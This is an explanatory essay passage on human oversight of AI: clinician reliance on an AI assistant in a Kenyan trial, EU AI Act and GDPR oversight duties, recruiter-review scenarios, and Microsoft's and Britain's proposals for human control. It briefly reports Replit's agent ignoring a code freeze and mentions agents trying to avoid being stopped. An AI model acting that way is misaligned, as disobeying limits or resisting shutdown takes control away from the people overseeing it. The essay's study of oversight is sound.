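| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 918. Neutral: 40. Somewhat or clearly not: 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 195. Partly: 573. Not at all: 232 |
| Was the clinician's choice to follow it or not justified? | Yes: 284. No: 716 |

Clinicians did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases. The panel judged at least 521 of those choices unjustified, a minimum that assumes it also judged all 195 cases of full compliance unjustified. The main problem was under-reliance, even though the organisation had worked hard to encourage use of the assistant.

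The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms had the opposite problem. Timing may be one reason, since they saw a suggestion as they judged each scan, whereas AI Consult's warnings arrived after the clinician had written down a decision. A late warning preserves the clinician's independent judgement, but acting on it means admitting a mistake and doing extra work. No study has compared the two arrangements in the same clinic.

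### What people say they want

A survey in Switzerland suggests that the public became more wary of AI as it spread. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, questioned 1,514 adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Both samples were representative of the Swiss population. Respondents considered seven kinds of decision and said how acceptable AI would be in each. They also chose between four levels of human control:

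1. Only people decide.
2. People decide with help from AI.
3. AI decides, but people can intervene.
4. AI decides alone.

The share of respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for decisions by people alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations, and the gaps between men and women and between levels of education widened. Even in 2023, only about a quarter of respondents wanted to exclude AI completely.

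The survey can't show that generative AI caused the change, and opinions may have shifted again since 2023. It also measured attitudes to AI in various decisions, which can differ from how people use their own tools. Programmers, for example, have let coding agents act without their approval more often as they gained experience.

Using AI does not guarantee better decisions either. More people now ask chatbots about their health, and they are free to ignore the answers. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

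### Measuring whether people follow good advice

Organisations can easily count how often staff follow a system, but staff with the same count can differ greatly in judgement. Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 warnings, 90 of them correct.

| | Correct warnings followed | Wrong warnings followed | Total followed | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 | 26 |
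| Second clinician | 79 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 80 | 12 |

Both clinicians follow 80% of warnings and might report the same trust in the system, but the first makes more than twice as many wrong choices. The right to overrule the system lets the second clinician reject bad advice, but it does not help the first recognise which advice is bad. Penda's count of unresolved warnings would be the same for both.

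Satisfaction can be even more misleading. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved their care, although their group still left a red warning unresolved in about a fifth of visits. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. An assistant that prevents unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care but leave patients less satisfied.

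To find out whether staff follow a system when it is right, an organisation needs experts to judge a sample of its advice, as the Kenyan trial did. Managers could then show clinicians which good warnings they had ignored and which bad ones they had followed. Ranking clinicians by how many warnings they resolve takes less work, but it puts pressure on them to accept the 4% of warnings that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

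## Legal and company rules that require human oversight

EU law will require that people can understand, overrule and stop the AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Many European employers, banks and public authorities will therefore have less freedom than Penda Health had to decide how their staff and AI systems work together. A company can document much of this oversight without its staff catching any more errors. In an experiment by European Commission researchers, professionals followed a discriminatory AI system's advice as often as a fair one's.

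### What the provider must build

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. A coding agent is usually not high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the main rule. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it is arguably misusing the system in this way.

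Paragraph 3 requires safeguards that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might display the original CV beside each score and instruct employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

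- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Point (b) requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but not to prevent or measure it. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained errors.

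None of these points requires a person to approve each output, so Baum and Laux read Article 14 as giving people a corrective role rather than an approving one.

### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 does require approval, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

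Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 16%. If the second officer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, both will confirm 40%. The requirement to check matches "separately" should prevent this, but their errors can still be related because the same resemblance can mislead two people working separately.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

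### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's side. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and report the problem if there is reason to think it poses a risk
- keep the tool's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
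- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them

Companies may treat the second duty as a formality. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can name the overseer, but it doesn't show whether that person has the skill or authority to overrule the system.

Article 26 does not mention time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file, but the article also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

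### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
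| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule in the third row could exempt some systems indefinitely. If a provider starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private employers could keep using it without complying with either article. The regulation's preamble uses the date when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market, which suggests that copies sold later would be exempt too.

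The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty to choose competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems is stricter, but applies only from the dates above.

### When a score decides the case

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

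Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. This reading gives companies a reason to add an employee who clicks "approve" on everything. Guidelines from EU data-protection authorities reject such token involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

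In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a person, and the lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, borrowers would be less protected, because the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

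The ruling was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers. It is hard to show how strongly an employer relies on the scores, because a high approval rate does not reveal whether recruiters read the files. How recruiters respond to wrong scores would be better evidence.

### A recruiter with 30 seconds per file

Hiring tools are among the high-risk AI systems for which the start date of the EU rules moved to December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for a group of jobs, and a tool scores them and recommends 100 people for interview and 500 for rejection. A recruiter checks every recommendation and has 30 seconds for each, or five hours in total. Reading each file properly would take four minutes, or 40 hours in total.

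| Article 14(4) | What the company can document | What the recruiter can do in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the tool | A manual and a training certificate | Remember the training, but not spot patterns across 600 files |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | Read the warning, but hardly act on it |
| (c) Interpret the output | An explanation beside each score | Read the explanation or skim the CV, but not compare them carefully |
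| (d) Disregard or override the output | An override button | Click the button, but seldom know when to |
| (e) Stop the tool | A stop button | Stop the tool, given a reason to |

Training and the stop button could work as intended, since neither depends on how long the recruiter spends on each file. But the recruiter could meet points (c) and (d) only formally, not in practice. Monitoring would have the same problem unless somebody also examined the overall results. Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply, and the tool recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The recruiter could not see this gap in any single file, even with more time. Someone who compared the totals would see it and could then check whether qualifications explain it.

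It is debatable whether this arrangement would be illegal. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee the tool "effectively" in 30 seconds per file. The provider could settle the matter by specifying at least four minutes per file in its instructions, which the employer would have to follow, but this would make the tool less attractive to employers who buy it to save time.

The employer could use the same five hours to read 75 files properly, including a random sample of rejections. It would probably learn more about the tool's errors this way than from 600 glances. However, at least 425 applicants would then be rejected without anyone looking at their files, which might break Article 22. A rule that requires a person to take part in each decision can therefore discourage a better use of that person's time.

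### Whether people can do what the rules require

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that lack of time is not the only problem with human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise flawed systems by reassuring the public that someone will catch the errors and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

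The second argument depends on what would happen without the promise of oversight. Suppose a benefits system makes 100 harmful errors a year and its overseers catch 20. If the agency would have used the system anyway, oversight prevents 20 errors. But if the promise of oversight persuaded the agency to replace an older process that made 50 errors, people now suffer 80 errors instead of 50.

Allegheny County's call screeners often caught their system's errors, so the first argument is too strong if it means that people never do. But lawmakers can't assume that a typical overseer will have the records and time those screeners had, or use them as well.

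The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of the kind of systems that the AI Act covers. In the experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected them.

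Following both systems equally lets some of the discrimination through. Suppose a company fills 100 jobs, each time choosing between an equally qualified man and woman. A fair system recommends 50 women and a discriminatory one recommends 30. A recruiter who follows 80% of recommendations, whether they favour the man or the woman, would hire 50 women with the fair system and 38 with the discriminatory one. The recruiter's overrides reduce the gap from 20 jobs to 12, but only because they are random. Correcting the system would remove the gap.

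In interviews after the experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time or a clearer screen would not change that priority. The experiment can't show how the same people would act in their own jobs, where they might know more about the applicants but also face more pressure from managers.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The recruiter with 30 seconds can override the tool but has too little access to information. Five hours of similar files could also weaken their self-control, and a target for filling jobs quickly could conflict with the intention to prevent discrimination.

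These conditions help identify why oversight fails. Article 14 mostly concerns power and information, which a provider can build into software. The overseer's self-control and intentions depend more on working hours, incentives and management, which the deployer controls. But the conditions come from a conceptual analysis, and an employer could not infer from meeting all four how many errors its recruiters catch.

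### A duty to prove that oversight works

One reply to Green is that lawmakers should keep oversight rules but improve them by requiring evidence that the oversight works. Green proposes something similar. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

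Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no test for this and no minimum share of errors they must catch. A regulator could ask a hiring tool's provider to plant 100 wrong recommendations among ordinary ones and count how many of the planted errors recruiters catch. If they caught 20, their true catch rate would probably be between 13% and 29%, and the provider could not reasonably rely on recruiters as its main safeguard.

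The provider's test would not be enough, because its testers might have four minutes per file while a customer's recruiters have 30 seconds. Employers would have to repeat the test under their own conditions, which takes time and could be hard for small companies. Testing with planted errors would also miss discrimination that shows only in the totals, so employers would have to compare results between groups.

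Regulators would also have to decide what catch rate is high enough. A low rate might be acceptable for a tool that rarely errs and whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but not for one that rejects people who will never learn why. The European Commission could address this without changing the law, because the Act requires it to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. If the guidelines only describe suitable buttons, warnings and training, Green's criticism will still apply.

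### Microsoft's rules for its models

The AI Act regulates companies, and some companies also write their own rules for how their models should treat human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for public comment. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft wants it to guide development from 2027.

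Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent has to invite candidates to interviews by Friday but the recruiter who must approve the list is ill, the agent should miss the deadline rather than send the invitations without approval.

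This addresses a problem that Article 14 largely leaves to the provider. A stop button is of little use if an agent tries to avoid being stopped. But the code doesn't give the recruiter more time or information, so a model could obey it while the recruiter approves a discriminatory list. A model may also disobey its instructions, as Replit's agent did when it ignored a code freeze, so Microsoft would still need to limit what its agents can access.

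A company can change the rules it sets for itself, and outsiders can't enforce them as they could a law. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, notes that Microsoft's draft code covers its in-house models, so it would not bind a hiring tool built on another developer's model.

### Britain's call for an international commitment

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the concern as AI that could improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would be based on four commitments:

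- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first commitment covers noticing and stopping a failure, but not reversing the damage. It also doesn't specify how much people should be involved or when, so a country could sign it whether it wants a person to approve every important action or only wants developers to be able to switch a system off.

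Those who promise control may also lack the means to exercise it. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Independent checks could supply some of the missing evidence, and so would a duty under the AI Act to prove that oversight works. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards could require developers to measure how often people notice a failing system and stop it in time, although the British announcement includes no commitment to such a test.
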